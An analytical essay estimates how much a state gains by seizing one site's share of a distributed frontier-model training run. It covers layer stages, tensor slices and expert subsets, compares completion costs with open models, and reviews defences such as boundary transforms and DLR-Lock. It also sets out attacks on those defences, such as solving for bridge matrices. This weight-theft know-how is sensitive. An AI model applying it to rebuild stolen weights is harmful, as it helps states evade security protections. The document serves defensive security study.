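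Matching Cursor's results would take more than matching its compute, because Cursor also has a popular product, records of real programming sessions and a team that had already trained earlier versions. The company has also moved on from open base models. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported in June 2026 that Cursor was training a model from scratch with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. It may have done so partly because it was criticized for not mentioning its Chinese base model at first, but it presumably also expected a better model.

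### What anyone can download

Epoch compares models with an index that combines many tests. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so four months may understate the lead.

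A second measure, the Artificial Analysis index, gives a similar delay. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on the index after 3.4 months. By then, the best closed model scored 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

These delays allow a rough estimate of whether a seized model would be worth finishing. Let r be the work left at the seizure, including post-training, as a share of the pretraining compute. The project would have needed rD days to finish, where D is the planned length of pretraining. If its model would then have been the best in the world, open models would match it G days later. The host, working at a share s of the original speed, needs rD/s days. Its lead over open models is

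lead = rD + G − rD/s = G − rD(1/s − 1)

In the illustrative run, D(1/s − 1) is 360 days. If G is 120 days, the host has no lead when more than a third of the work remains. The table adds post-training equal to 10% of pretraining and also shows a longer delay of six and a half months.

| Seized at | Host's model ready after | Lead if G is 120 days | Lead if G is 195 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pretraining | 270 days | −96 days | −21 days |
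| 70% | 180 days | −24 days | 51 days |
| 90% | 90 days | 48 days | 123 days |
| End of pretraining | 45 days | 84 days | 159 days |

A host that seized the checkpoint at 70% and followed the original plan would finish about three weeks after an equally good model had become free to download. If it instead started lowering the learning rate immediately, and spread the decrease over a tenth of the run's length, its model would be ready after 90 days. Open models would match the project's planned model on day 156, but the host's version would be slightly weaker than planned, so its lead would be somewhat less than 66 days. The host would still gain more from finishing early than from reducing the loss by the last fraction of a percent.

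The longer delay in the table is realistic for some uses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. A state that wanted the model for hacking would therefore gain more by seizing it than the general index implies. But the free alternative is already powerful. In Epoch's tests, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

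An unusually large run would increase the host's lead if open developers could not afford the same compute, but size alone does not guarantee this. Epoch speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 80 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index, and Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4.

The baseline would also fall if companies stopped publishing their best weights. Most of the leading open models come from a few Chinese developers, which could quickly change their release policies. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. If all such releases ended around the time of a seizure, the host could take a year to finish its model and still have a better one than anyone could download.

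Secret methods would help the host only if they had already shaped the weights. The host benefits from a better design or training mix used in pretraining, even without understanding it, because the checkpoint already reflects it. The host would have to discover a secret post-training method independently, though that can happen fast. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason, and DeepSeek published R1, with a description of its method, four months later.

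## Replacing the layers that the seized site did not hold

Suppose the host state seizes the third of the five sites in the illustrative run, where the chips were training layers 41 to 60, and the project has kept every other stage out of the country. The host has 20 whole layers with 200 billion weights, all from the same moment in training and ready to load, but it can't run them on text. Layer 41 takes in lists of 28,672 numbers computed by the first 40 layers. No document explains what those numbers represent, because the encoding emerges during training, and a second run of the same design would produce a different one. Layer 60 outputs another list in a similar encoding, which the last 40 layers would turn into a prediction.

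The first and last sites are a little more useful than the middle ones. The first site holds the embedding table, which converts each token into its initial list of numbers. The host state can therefore run text through the site's 20 layers and train a new output matrix on the result, which would give it a crude language model. The last site holds the original output matrix, but its layers need activations from the 80 layers before them.

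A middle stage contains a lot of knowledge. Each layer adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives, and some of these corrections supply facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city where a landmark stands. They found that layers near the middle mattered most, and they could change a single fact by editing the weights of one layer. The host can't look up such facts directly, because the seized layers need input in the form that the missing earlier layers produced. It has to train new layers before and after the seized ones until the whole model works.

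The share of the weights that a state seizes is a poor guide to how much work it takes to replace the missing layers. Martic and colleagues tested how hard it is to complete partial image classifiers and game-playing agents, and found that the difficulty depended more on the type and location of the missing weights than on their number.

### What the seized layers save on each token

A host with a fifth of the layers saves less than a fifth of the work on each token, even if it freezes those layers (leaves their weights unchanged) and trains only the 80 new ones. If the forward pass through one layer takes 1 unit of work, the backward pass takes 2: one for the gradients of the layer's input, which the layer below needs, and one for the gradients of its own weights.

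| Frozen layers | Cost of the frozen layers | Cost of the new layers | Total | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 × 3 | 300 | 100% |
| First 20 | 20 × 1 | 80 × 3 | 260 | 87% |
| Middle or last 20 | 20 × 2 | 80 × 3 | 280 | 93% |

If the first 20 layers are frozen, the backward pass can stop at layer 21, because nothing below it needs an update. Frozen layers above new ones still have to pass gradients down to them, so there the host avoids computing only the gradients of the frozen weights. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on making published models hard to modify, explains that if an attacker skips passing gradients through the frozen layers, the earlier layers get a biased signal and train badly.

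Freezing a share f of the layers reduces the training compute per token to 1 − 2f/3 of the full amount if the frozen layers come first, and to 1 − f/3 if they come anywhere else. A host that also had a copy of a neighbouring stage would therefore still need 73% of the full compute per token in the first case and 87% in the second. Even a host that lacked only the last 20 layers would need 47%.

Storing the output of a frozen first stage would not help much either. It would save computation only when the host reused the same text, and a pretraining run uses most of its text only once. Storing the activations for 20 trillion tokens would also take more than a million terabytes.

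While frozen, the seized layers can't adapt to the new ones. A sensible host would probably freeze them only at first, while the new layers are still random and would produce gradients that damage the seized weights. It would then train all the layers together, and each token would take as much compute as in training from scratch.

Large savings must therefore come from needing fewer tokens. If the host needs a share k of the original tokens and pays a share p of the original cost for each, the completion cost is

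c = k × p

With a frozen middle stage, p is 0.93. To finish in 90 days, as the original run did, the host could train on only about 21% of the tokens at its one site.

### Boundary transforms step by step

One of the few measurements of how many tokens old weights save comes from an attack on a model whose layers no longer fit together. Long and colleagues wanted to protect a run against a participant who collects its stages one after another. Their boundary transforms change the code at each boundary at regular intervals. Let V be the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. Each change has four steps:

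1. The site with the earlier stage generates a random invertible matrix T and its inverse, T⁻¹.
2. It multiplies its own last matrix by T, so that V becomes VT.
3. It sends the pair to the next site, which replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both sites delete T and T⁻¹.

Since VT × T⁻¹U = VU, the complete model computes the same function as before. But a stage saved before the change no longer works with a neighbouring stage saved after it.

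Suppose the list has only one number, and successive transforms multiply it by 4, then 0.5, then 3. A stage saved after the first transform outputs 4 times the original number. A copy of the next stage saved after the third transform divides its input by 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6, so the result is a third too small. To join the two copies, the attacker needs the missing factor of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Someone who was present only for the third transform knows the 3 but not the 0.5.

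In a real model the missing factor is a whole matrix, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. A participant who saw two consecutive time steps would know it, so newcomers have to wait two steps before joining.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around its main calculation and add it to the output, strengthen the protection. Because the input and output now use different codes, the software has to put an extra matrix on each connection, and that matrix depends on the transforms on both sides. A saved stage then has to match both of its neighbours at once.

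The team's preferred transforms are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. They keep rounding errors small, and they did not disturb training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights finished with a validation loss of 3.27 with these transforms and 3.28 without any. Transforms that also stretched the lists did more harm, and the final loss was 5.09 with the strongest version tested.

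However, the software also has to convert the optimizer state into the new code, which is impossible for Adam's running average of squared gradients because squaring removes the signs. Long and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer that keeps only the average of the gradients themselves. A project that preferred Adam would have to change its training method to use the transforms.

Applying a transform every 100 training steps slightly lengthened training and added less than 1% to memory use. In ordinary use of a finished model, one transform every 30 seconds added about 3% to response time, 0.1% to traffic and 10% to memory use. Rounding errors did not noticeably affect the model's answers after 10,000 transforms at 32-bit precision. At 16-bit precision, they eventually made the model useless unless the software kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

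In the illustrative run, each matrix T would have about 822 million entries and occupy 6.6 gigabytes at 64-bit precision. At the normal rate of traffic between stages, it would cross the border in under a twentieth of a second.

### An attacker with every layer, scrambled

To test the protection, Long and colleagues gave a simulated attacker every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, each with a transform from a different time. The combined model started with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then fine-tuned the model on web text and compared the amount of training this took with training from scratch.

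Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed from scratch, and reaching 17 took at least 80%. The old weights saved a smaller share of the compute when the target was stricter, which is a disadvantage for a host that wants to match a frontier model. One possible explanation is that the old weights give a head start worth a fairly fixed number of tokens.

The 60% is not a minimum for every attacker with scrambled layers. This model had a mismatch between every pair of layers, whereas an attacker who collected all five stages of the illustrative run would have only four mismatches to repair. The researchers' learning rates suggest that fewer mismatches are easier to repair. With few mismatches, the best rate was close to the one for light fine-tuning, and with many it was close to the one for training from scratch.

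An attacker could also freeze all the weights and train only the bridge matrices. For Llama 3.2 1B, this would mean training about 63 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of the model's size. If this worked, it might take much less compute than the fine-tuning that Long and colleagues tested.

There is a faster method if the same text passes through the model at both times. Let X be the activations the attacker recorded at a boundary at the earlier time, and X′ those it recorded for the same text at the later time. Then

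X′ = X × (bridge matrix)

and the attacker can solve for the bridge matrix with ordinary linear algebra. At the width of the illustrative model, this takes at least 28,672 tokens, which pass a boundary in about a hundredth of a second. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this would reduce the cost of completing the model almost to zero.

They consider the attack impractical because large runs rarely repeat text, and during training the weights also change between one appearance of a text and the next. An attacker who held an earlier stage both times could instead send the same made-up activations twice. The project could catch this by comparing the stage's output with its usual output and with that of other copies of the same stage. A run with one site per stage has no other copies, so a host that secretly controlled a site before the seizure would be harder to catch.

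None of this protects a stage that the host seizes at a single moment. All 20 of its layers carry transforms from the same time, so they fit together perfectly. Only the codes at its two ends have changed, and new layers that start from random weights can learn these codes as easily as any others.

### Relearning part of every layer

Sakamoto and colleagues studied a different case, in which part of each layer has been replaced rather than lost. Their method, DLR-Lock, swaps each layer's MLP, the part that processes every token separately, for a long chain of thin layers that computes nearly the same result. The altered model is still practical to run but takes far more resources to fine-tune. The team then tested what resources an attacker would need to undo the change.

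The attacker copied everything except the altered parts and trained new, ordinary MLPs from random weights to replace them. MLPs contain about 44% of the weights in the model, Qwen3-0.6B. The attacker first trained each new MLP to reproduce the output of the chain it replaced, then trained them all together to imitate the complete model's predictions.

The least compute that reached the best range of results was 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about a fifth of the compute-optimal amount for training a model of that size from scratch. Results were still improving when the tests ended, so the team treats this figure as a lower bound on the compute needed for full recovery.

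That fifth would be a misleading estimate of the compute needed to complete the model. The compute-optimal amount assumes roughly 20 tokens per weight, but Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or about 60,000 per weight for this model. The recovery took less than 0.01% of that run's compute. The recovered model was not fully equivalent to the original, but it was far closer than that share would suggest.

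The attacker, however, could run the complete model, observe the correct input and output of every missing part, and check its progress against the correct predictions. A host with one stage can do none of this, but recordings of the traffic between sites, or access to the finished model, could give it some of these abilities.

The experiments also show why a host can't expect a working model from rebuilding each part separately. When Sakamoto and colleagues fitted each part of the altered model on its own, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.5 to 182, because small errors accumulated from layer to layer. Training all the altered parts together reduced perplexity to 23.4.

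The choice of text also affected recovery. In a longer recovery test, an attacker using the same text collection that was used to alter the model reached a perplexity of 15.20. With the same compute, the attacker reached 15.70 using a cleaned collection of other web text and 16.05 using a raw one. The host of a middle stage might hold no training text.

The team did not measure the cost of replacing only some of the altered layers. They expect it to be between the cost of full recovery and the cost of fine-tuning the altered model directly. Measuring it would not show how much one isolated stage is worth, because the attacker in that test would still have a complete, working model.

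### When only a few layers are missing

If several host states pooled their stages, they might lack only one. Research on making models smaller gives some idea of how well the model would work without it. Engineers often remove layers from a finished model to make it faster, and this can do little damage.

*PanGu-π Pro* (2024) describes tests that skipped one, two or three neighbouring layers and measured the effect on three language tasks, to identify the layers worth keeping. The team then started a 1-billion-weight model from selected layers and neurons of a 7-billion-weight model. The smaller model reached a lower loss this way than when it started from random weights.

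In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of layers from open models. For some models, scores on question-answering tests fell little until about half the layers were gone, provided the researchers briefly fine-tuned the rest. Beyond a certain point, scores dropped sharply.

The loss may be larger than question-answering tests show. NVIDIA removed 16 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B (pruning), then retrained the rest with the full model as teacher (distillation), using 94 billion tokens, less than 1% of the original amount. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 65% to 59%, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from about 49% to 17%. The removed layers evidently mattered more for working through a problem than for recalling facts.

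These results are encouraging for a coalition with four of the five stages. Replacing the missing stage with an average of its neighbours, as *All is Not Lost* proposes, might already give it a working model to improve. But researchers who shorten a model can choose which layers to remove, and they normally keep both ends. A state with a single stage lacks at least one end and most of the middle.

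### When most of the layers are missing

The closest experiment to a host's position uses small image classifiers. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an attacker could work out a model's weights from the power consumption of the chip that runs it. In simulations, the attack recovered the early layers first and deeper layers were much harder to recover, so the paper tested what an attacker could do with the early layers alone.

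In tests on three networks, with 8, 11 and 21 layers, the attacker kept the recovered layers, gave the rest new random weights and fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 labelled images. In all three, the more layers the attacker had, the fewer images it needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original accuracy.

The largest of those networks had about 11 million weights, roughly 1/90,000 as many as the illustrative model. The test also measured the number of images, whereas the work of completing the model is measured in compute. Early layers of image networks mostly detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any picture, so layers from a freely available network might have helped nearly as much.

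For language models, the best evidence comes from a method called Inheritune. *When Attention Collapses* (2024) reports that many deeper layers of GPT-2 models contribute little, so the method starts a smaller model from the early layers of a larger one and continues training. The smaller models needed about half as many steps to reach the same loss as models of equal size trained from scratch. Some eventually reached a lower loss than the models trained from scratch reached with twice as many steps.

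The two largest GPT-2 versions tested started with every layer they needed and required only one round of this training. Even so, they took about half the usual number of steps. A host that rebuilds the illustrative model starts with only a fifth of its layers, so it would probably save less. The saving might be larger at frontier scale, but these models are too small to test that.

Methods for enlarging models start with a complete small model and add to it. In *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), Du and colleagues built a deeper model by repeating the layers of a smaller trained one. Their model with 7 billion weights needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that normally took 300 billion. A host could try the same by replacing the 80 missing layers with copies of the 20 it holds. But Du's smaller model could already predict text, whereas a middle stage cannot do so on its own.

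A small model can also help train a larger one. In *Knowledge Inheritance for Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), the large model trains partly on the text and partly on the small model's predictions. The weight given to those predictions falls steadily during training, because the large model eventually becomes better than the small one.

Any host can use this method with an open model it downloads. The method might make retraining cheaper, but that saving does not depend on the seizure and should not count towards the value of the stage. The useful comparison is between a host that has the stage and one with the same chips and free models but no stage.

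An open model could also supply the missing layers themselves. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues joined the lower layers of one image network to the upper layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them to translate. The combined network often worked almost as well as the originals. A host could place its stage inside an open language model and train a translating layer at each end. The result might be little better than the open model alone, but this possibility is one reason not to treat current estimates as a minimum.

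### A shallower model from the seized layers

The host could build a shallower model from the 20 layers it has, adding new layers where needed, instead of rebuilding all 100. The shallower model would take less compute to process each token but would perform somewhat worse.

The Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.826 for a model with 200 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, 1.4% above the full model's 1.801. Training this smaller model from scratch would take a fifth of the original compute, or 90 days at the seized site. Starting from the seized layers would cut that to 45 days if it halved the number of steps, as in the GPT-2 tests. A 40-layer model would come within 0.7% of the full model's loss and take 180 days to train from scratch.

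The scaling law does not account for a model's shape, and 20 layers would be unusually few for a model this wide. The host would also lose part of the original's value, since the 20-layer model's predicted loss is equal to what the full model would reach after only 37% of its training tokens. Still, building the 20-layer model is probably a better use of one stage than reconstructing the full model, especially for the host of the first stage, which has the early layers that Inheritune starts from.

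### A range for the completion cost

No one has published a measurement of how much training it would take to complete a large language model with 80% of its layers missing. Long and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps a large subset of the weights fixed and trains the rest, but they do not test this case. A laboratory could run a small test cheaply by deleting four fifths of the layers from one of Ai2's small Olmo models and counting the training tokens needed to restore its performance. The result would not settle the question for a model with a trillion weights, but repeating the test at several sizes would show whether the training saved by keeping the remaining layers grows or shrinks with model size.

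The only certain upper limit on the training the host needs is the full amount required from scratch, since it can always discard the stage. No lower limit above zero has been proven. In the language model experiments that did not use a full model as teacher, old weights reduced the tokens or steps needed to between about half and four fifths of the usual number. Each experiment started with more than the host would have: every layer in scrambled form, every layer of a smaller model, or a small model that already worked.

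On that evidence, the host would probably need at least 60% of the original tokens. The completion cost would then be between 0.5 and 1, probably in the upper half of that range. The table gives the cost and the time at the seized site for several possible results.

| Tokens needed | First stage, frozen throughout | Any other stage, frozen throughout | Seized layers trained as well |
|---|---|---|---|
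| 100% | 0.87 (390 days) | 0.93 (420 days) | 1.00 (450 days) |
| 80% | 0.69 (312 days) | 0.75 (336 days) | 0.80 (360 days) |
| 60% | 0.52 (234 days) | 0.56 (252 days) | 0.60 (270 days) |
| 20% | 0.17 (78 days) | 0.19 (84 days) | 0.20 (90 days) |

These figures assume that the host seizes the stage at the end of pretraining and already has suitable text and working code. A stage seized midway through the run would probably save less, because its weights would be further from their final values.

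Even at the favourable end of the range, a host with only one site's chips would finish too late to get ahead of free models. If post-training takes another 45 days at the seized site, the project would have needed only 9 days with all five sites. If open models match the project's finished model 120 days later, they do so on day 129. A host with a completion cost of 0.5 would finish on day 270, about 140 days after that. To finish first, it would need a completion cost below about 0.19.

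## What slices of layers and subsets of experts are worth

If the project divides its model into slices or by experts, the host state seizes part of every layer, rather than only the layers in a single stage, but it lacks most of each layer.

### One layer on two sites

About two thirds of a standard layer's weights are in the MLP, which multiplies its input by a matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B. One column of A and the matching row of B make up a neuron. The column determines how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and the row determines what it adds to the output.

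NVIDIA's widely used method, introduced in *Megatron-LM* (2019), gives each device some of the neurons. The smallest case has two sites with one neuron each. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column of A | (1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Neuron's response | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1 |
| Row of B | (2, −1) | (−5, 4) |
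| Partial result | (6, −3) | (−5, 4) |

The partial results add up to the correct output, (1, 1). Each site's result has one number with the wrong sign, and the site can't correct it without the other site's result.

Cutting A by rows would be worse because the sites would have to add their results together before applying the nonlinear function. Site 1 would hold the row (1, −1) and receive only the first input number, and site 2 would hold (1, 3) and receive only the second. Their results, (2, −2) and (1, 3), add up to the right responses of 3 and 1. If each site set its negative numbers to zero before adding, the total would be (3, 3). Cutting A by columns and B by rows avoids this extra sum, so the sites add their results only once for the whole MLP.

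The other third of the layer is attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones. It consists of many heads, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual division, in which each device gets a subset of them. In the illustrative run, one of the five sites would hold about 22,900 of the 114,688 neurons in every layer and, if the heads had a common width of 128, about 45 of the 224 heads.

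### Why slices rarely cross borders

The 400 successive sums in each step of the illustrative run come from attention and the MLP. Each needs one sum in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). If each sum takes one 50-millisecond round trip between countries, the chips wait 20 seconds per step. A step otherwise takes 20 seconds, so the 90-day run would take 180 days.

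A ring of five sites would be slower still, because each sum would take eight one-way trips. At 25 milliseconds per trip, the wait rises to 80 seconds and the run to 450 days. One site could train the model alone in the same time, so the only benefit of using the other four would be secrecy.

The project could hide much of the waiting by working on several batches in turn, but it would still have to send 59 terabytes a second out of each site. That would fill nearly 1,200 optical channels of 400 gigabits a second each, compared with three for a boundary between stages.

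A host state is more likely to find slices of layers inside one building, where engineers often divide a layer among the chips of a single server. If staff or soldiers destroy some of the chips, the host may have, for example, 20 layers that each lack an eighth of their neurons and attention heads. Large sites usually run several copies of the same layers, so the host can probably get the missing part from another server.

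### What a fifth of every layer could seed

A seized slice can work as a thin network. Each neuron still has both its input and output weights, and the activations keep their full width of 28,672 numbers, so the host could run the slice without the missing neurons and attention heads. However, Megatron-LM also divides the embedding table. The site would hold embeddings for only a fifth of the vocabulary, and the host would have to train the rest before the network could run.

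Research on narrowing finished models suggests that the thin network would perform very badly at first. Width pruning removes neurons, heads or entire positions in the activations from every layer. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) reports that removing a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B in this way lowered its average score on six multiple-choice tests from 65.4% to 53.9%, and removing half lowered it to 37.4%. Random guessing would score about 33%. The seized slice lacks four fifths of the model, and nobody selected its contents for their usefulness.

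Larger models lose less accuracy when parts of them are removed. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 72.1% to 66.5%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 65.4% to 47.6%. A model with a trillion weights might lose even less, but these results depended on selecting which parts to keep, and a host state would get only the parts held at the site it seized.

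Developers routinely turn narrowed models into good ones by training them further. NVIDIA's *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes reducing Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion weights. NVIDIA narrowed the activations from 4,096 numbers to 3,072 and the MLPs from 14,336 neurons to 9,216, then trained the result to imitate the original model's predictions. The narrowed model scored about 41% on the math benchmark GSM8K, compared with 17% for a version NVIDIA made by removing half the layers.

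The French company Mistral went further with its *Ministral 3* (2026) models. It cut a model with 24 billion weights to 14 billion, then to 8 billion and then to 3 billion, training each version with a larger model as teacher. This took much less compute than training each from scratch. The smallest has about an eighth of the original weights, a smaller share than the host's fifth, but Mistral reached it in three cuts with training in between.

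The host can't copy these procedures because each begins with a complete model. Engineers run text through the whole network to decide which parts to keep. *Small LLMs* (2026), for example, describes measuring how strongly each channel responds. An earlier NVIDIA paper, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), also describes adding information from the discarded heads to the remaining ones. The host has neither the discarded heads nor the teacher model.

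The host's lack of choice over which slice it gets may matter less than it seems, provided it trains the slice afterwards. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, removed neurons from the MLPs of Llama 3.2 1B and trained the rest on Python code. After moderate training, models that had lost random parts did as well as those that had lost the least important ones. In one run, training restored performance after the team removed 80% of the neurons, although they had first prepared that model for pruning. For a given size and amount of data, a pruned model also reached a lower loss than one trained from scratch or distilled from a larger teacher.

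*DRPruning* (2024) supports the same conclusion. Its pruning runs on Llama 2 kept different parts from one run to the next, with no significant difference in perplexity. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) provides weaker support. It found that the choice of individual weights to remove mattered little in larger models, but only after a repair step that used the original model.

It matters whether the kept parts belong together. *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* (2023) tested ways to start a small model with weights from a larger one, mainly in image recognition. Evenly spaced, consecutive and random selections worked about equally well as long as they kept the same positions in every matrix, as a slice cut in the usual way does.

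For a host that would settle for a smaller model, a slice is therefore probably a better start than 20 whole layers. Both have 200 billion weights, but the slice keeps part of each of the 100 layers and a path from input to output. To rebuild the full model, the host could add the missing neurons with output weights of zero, so that they change nothing at first, and train from there. Freezing the slice would save only about 7% of the compute per token, the same as freezing a middle stage. The host could save more only if starting from the slice reduced the number of tokens needed, and nobody has measured that reduction for an arbitrary fifth of a large model. Michaud and colleagues' results don't provide that figure because they cover one small model and one kind of text.

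### How tokens reach their experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are alternative MLPs. The router scores them for every token, and the layer adds up the outputs of the best few:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here x is the token's list of activations, E₁ to Eₖ are the selected experts and g₁ to gₖ are weights derived from the router's scores. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

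DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight per token. Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5, has 384 and also uses eight, plus one shared expert. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) lists Kimi K2 at 1,026 billion weights, of which 32 billion are used for any one token.

These figures show how much of the model every site would have to hold. Let t be the number of weights that every token uses, and u the number in one expert per layer, added up over all layers. The whole model has t + 384u = 1,026 billion weights, and each token uses t + 8u = 32 billion, so u is about 2.6 billion and t about 11 billion. The weights counted in t are those of the attention layers, the embeddings, the routers, the shared experts and a first layer that isn't divided into experts. They make up about 1% of the model but a third of the weights used on each token.

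Suppose the project assigns the experts to five countries at random. Each of the eight that a token needs is at a given site with a probability of about 0.2, so the site has 1.6 of them on average. The chance that it has all eight in a given layer is

0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0000026

or about 3 tokens in a million. For half of all tokens the site has one expert or none. A token also needs new experts in each of the model's 60 mixture-of-experts layers, so practically no token could pass through the whole model as intended.

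Spreading experts across borders also slows training. With one round trip per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, 60 layers need 120 round trips per step, which take 6 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. A project could reduce the traffic by restricting each token to experts in a few places. DeepSeek did this inside its cluster by limiting each token to four servers. With a similar rule between countries, one host would more often have all the experts a token needed. If all eight experts had to come from the same country, a site would have the full set for about a fifth of tokens in any one layer.

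### Running the model with most experts missing

The host can delete the missing experts from the router's list instead of reproducing the original choices, and the router will select the best eight of those that remain. Engineers shrink finished models the same way. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares two methods that remove the same share of experts from every layer and leave the attention layers and shared experts untouched. Expert pruning is therefore a much closer match to a seizure than anything available for whole layers.

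REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues, scores each expert by the average size of its contribution:

S = average of g(x) × ‖E(x)‖

The average covers only the tokens for which the router chose that expert, so a rarely used expert can score highly if it contributes a lot when it is used. REAP removes the lowest-scoring experts without further training.

Removing half of Kimi K2's experts did surprisingly little harm to its programming. The average score on two sets of coding problems fell from 63.1% to 62.4%, and the score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software repairs, rose slightly from 55.4% to 57.6%. Other skills declined more. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and the score for using software tools over several turns fell from 35.5% to 16.4%.

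Performance depended heavily on which experts were removed. When Lasby and colleagues instead removed the half that the router used least often, the coding average dropped to 5.6% and the pruned model solved none of the software repair tasks.

*Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) tests keeping as few as a quarter of the experts, and includes random selection among the methods it compares. Its own method, OptEP, looks for the set of experts that together best reproduces each layer's original output. It can then adjust the remaining experts' weights to bring the output closer to the original. The table gives scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts per layer and scores 97.6% with all of them.

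| How the experts were chosen | 32 kept | 48 kept | 64 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Most often used | 0.1% | 0.3% | 93.2% |
| REAP | 84.1% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| OptEP, with adjusted weights | 94.7% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

If a site held a random fifth of the experts, it would have about 26 per layer, fewer than in any column. Keeping less than a quarter of the experts led to substantial losses even with careful selection. A seized site therefore has too few experts for these methods, and the ones it has are random rather than selected.

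A coalition of host states might not do much better at first. With 96 of its 128 experts kept at random, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored zero on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 66.7% for the full model. Four of the five host states together would have only slightly more, about 102 experts. GLM-4.5-Air, which has a shared expert, scored 22.4% with 96 experts kept, compared with 65.3% for the full model. The shared expert may have helped, though the two models differ in other ways.

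How well a random subset of experts works also depends on luck. In *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2026) repeated random pruning six times on two smaller models. With a quarter of the experts kept, the perplexity of Qwen1.5-MoE on encyclopedia text averaged 921, with a standard deviation of 744. Their own method of choosing experts reduced it to 146, which is still far too high for a usable model. With three quarters kept, the average under random pruning was about 13.

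OptEP succeeded with the same share of experts, probably mainly because the task was different, although the models also differ in size and age. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues chose experts using solved mathematics problems and then tested mathematics, while Zeng and colleagues chose them using general text and tested a range of skills. Lasby and colleagues saw the same effect directly. When they selected experts using general web text instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. A well-chosen quarter of the experts can perform very well on a specialized task, but there is no evidence that any quarter preserves the model's general abilities.

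This gives the project an option it lacks with stages. It could measure which experts contribute most to a dangerous skill, such as writing attack software, and keep those in a country it trusts. The ranking can change during training, so the project would have to repeat the measurement and sometimes move experts. Old copies would remain in the archives of their former sites.

### What further training would have to replace

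A broken model can still be a good starting point for further training. In the Kimi K2 example, a site with the trunk and 77 of the 384 experts has about 214 billion weights, or 21% of the total. Because every token passes through the trunk, those weights account for roughly 47% of the compute an average token requires. Freezing them while training new experts would reduce training compute per token by about 16%, compared with 7% for freezing a middle stage.

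The host also has the original embeddings, the routers and all the attention layers, so it can train new experts on the error in the final prediction from the start. Completing the model therefore probably takes less training than if the host held a stage with the same share of the weights. How much less is unknown, because Zeng and colleagues did no training after pruning, and OptEP's weight adjustment compares each layer with the output of the full set of experts, which the host doesn't have.

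The starting loss would be a poor measure of how much training the surviving parts save. A perplexity of 921 is much better than that of random weights, but a new model passes that level very early in training. The saving depends mainly on whether the surviving attention layers and experts speed up the long later part of the run. A laboratory could test this by deleting a random four fifths of the experts from an open model and training new ones on ordinary text. Nearly all the public results on expert pruning come from attempts to avoid such training.

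The host could also keep only its 77 experts per layer and train them as a smaller model. This model would need as much compute per token as before, because the router would still use eight experts for each token, but the host would not have to train new experts from random weights. This might be the fastest use of the site for a state that wanted a model with one skill, such as programming.

### Sites with specialised experts

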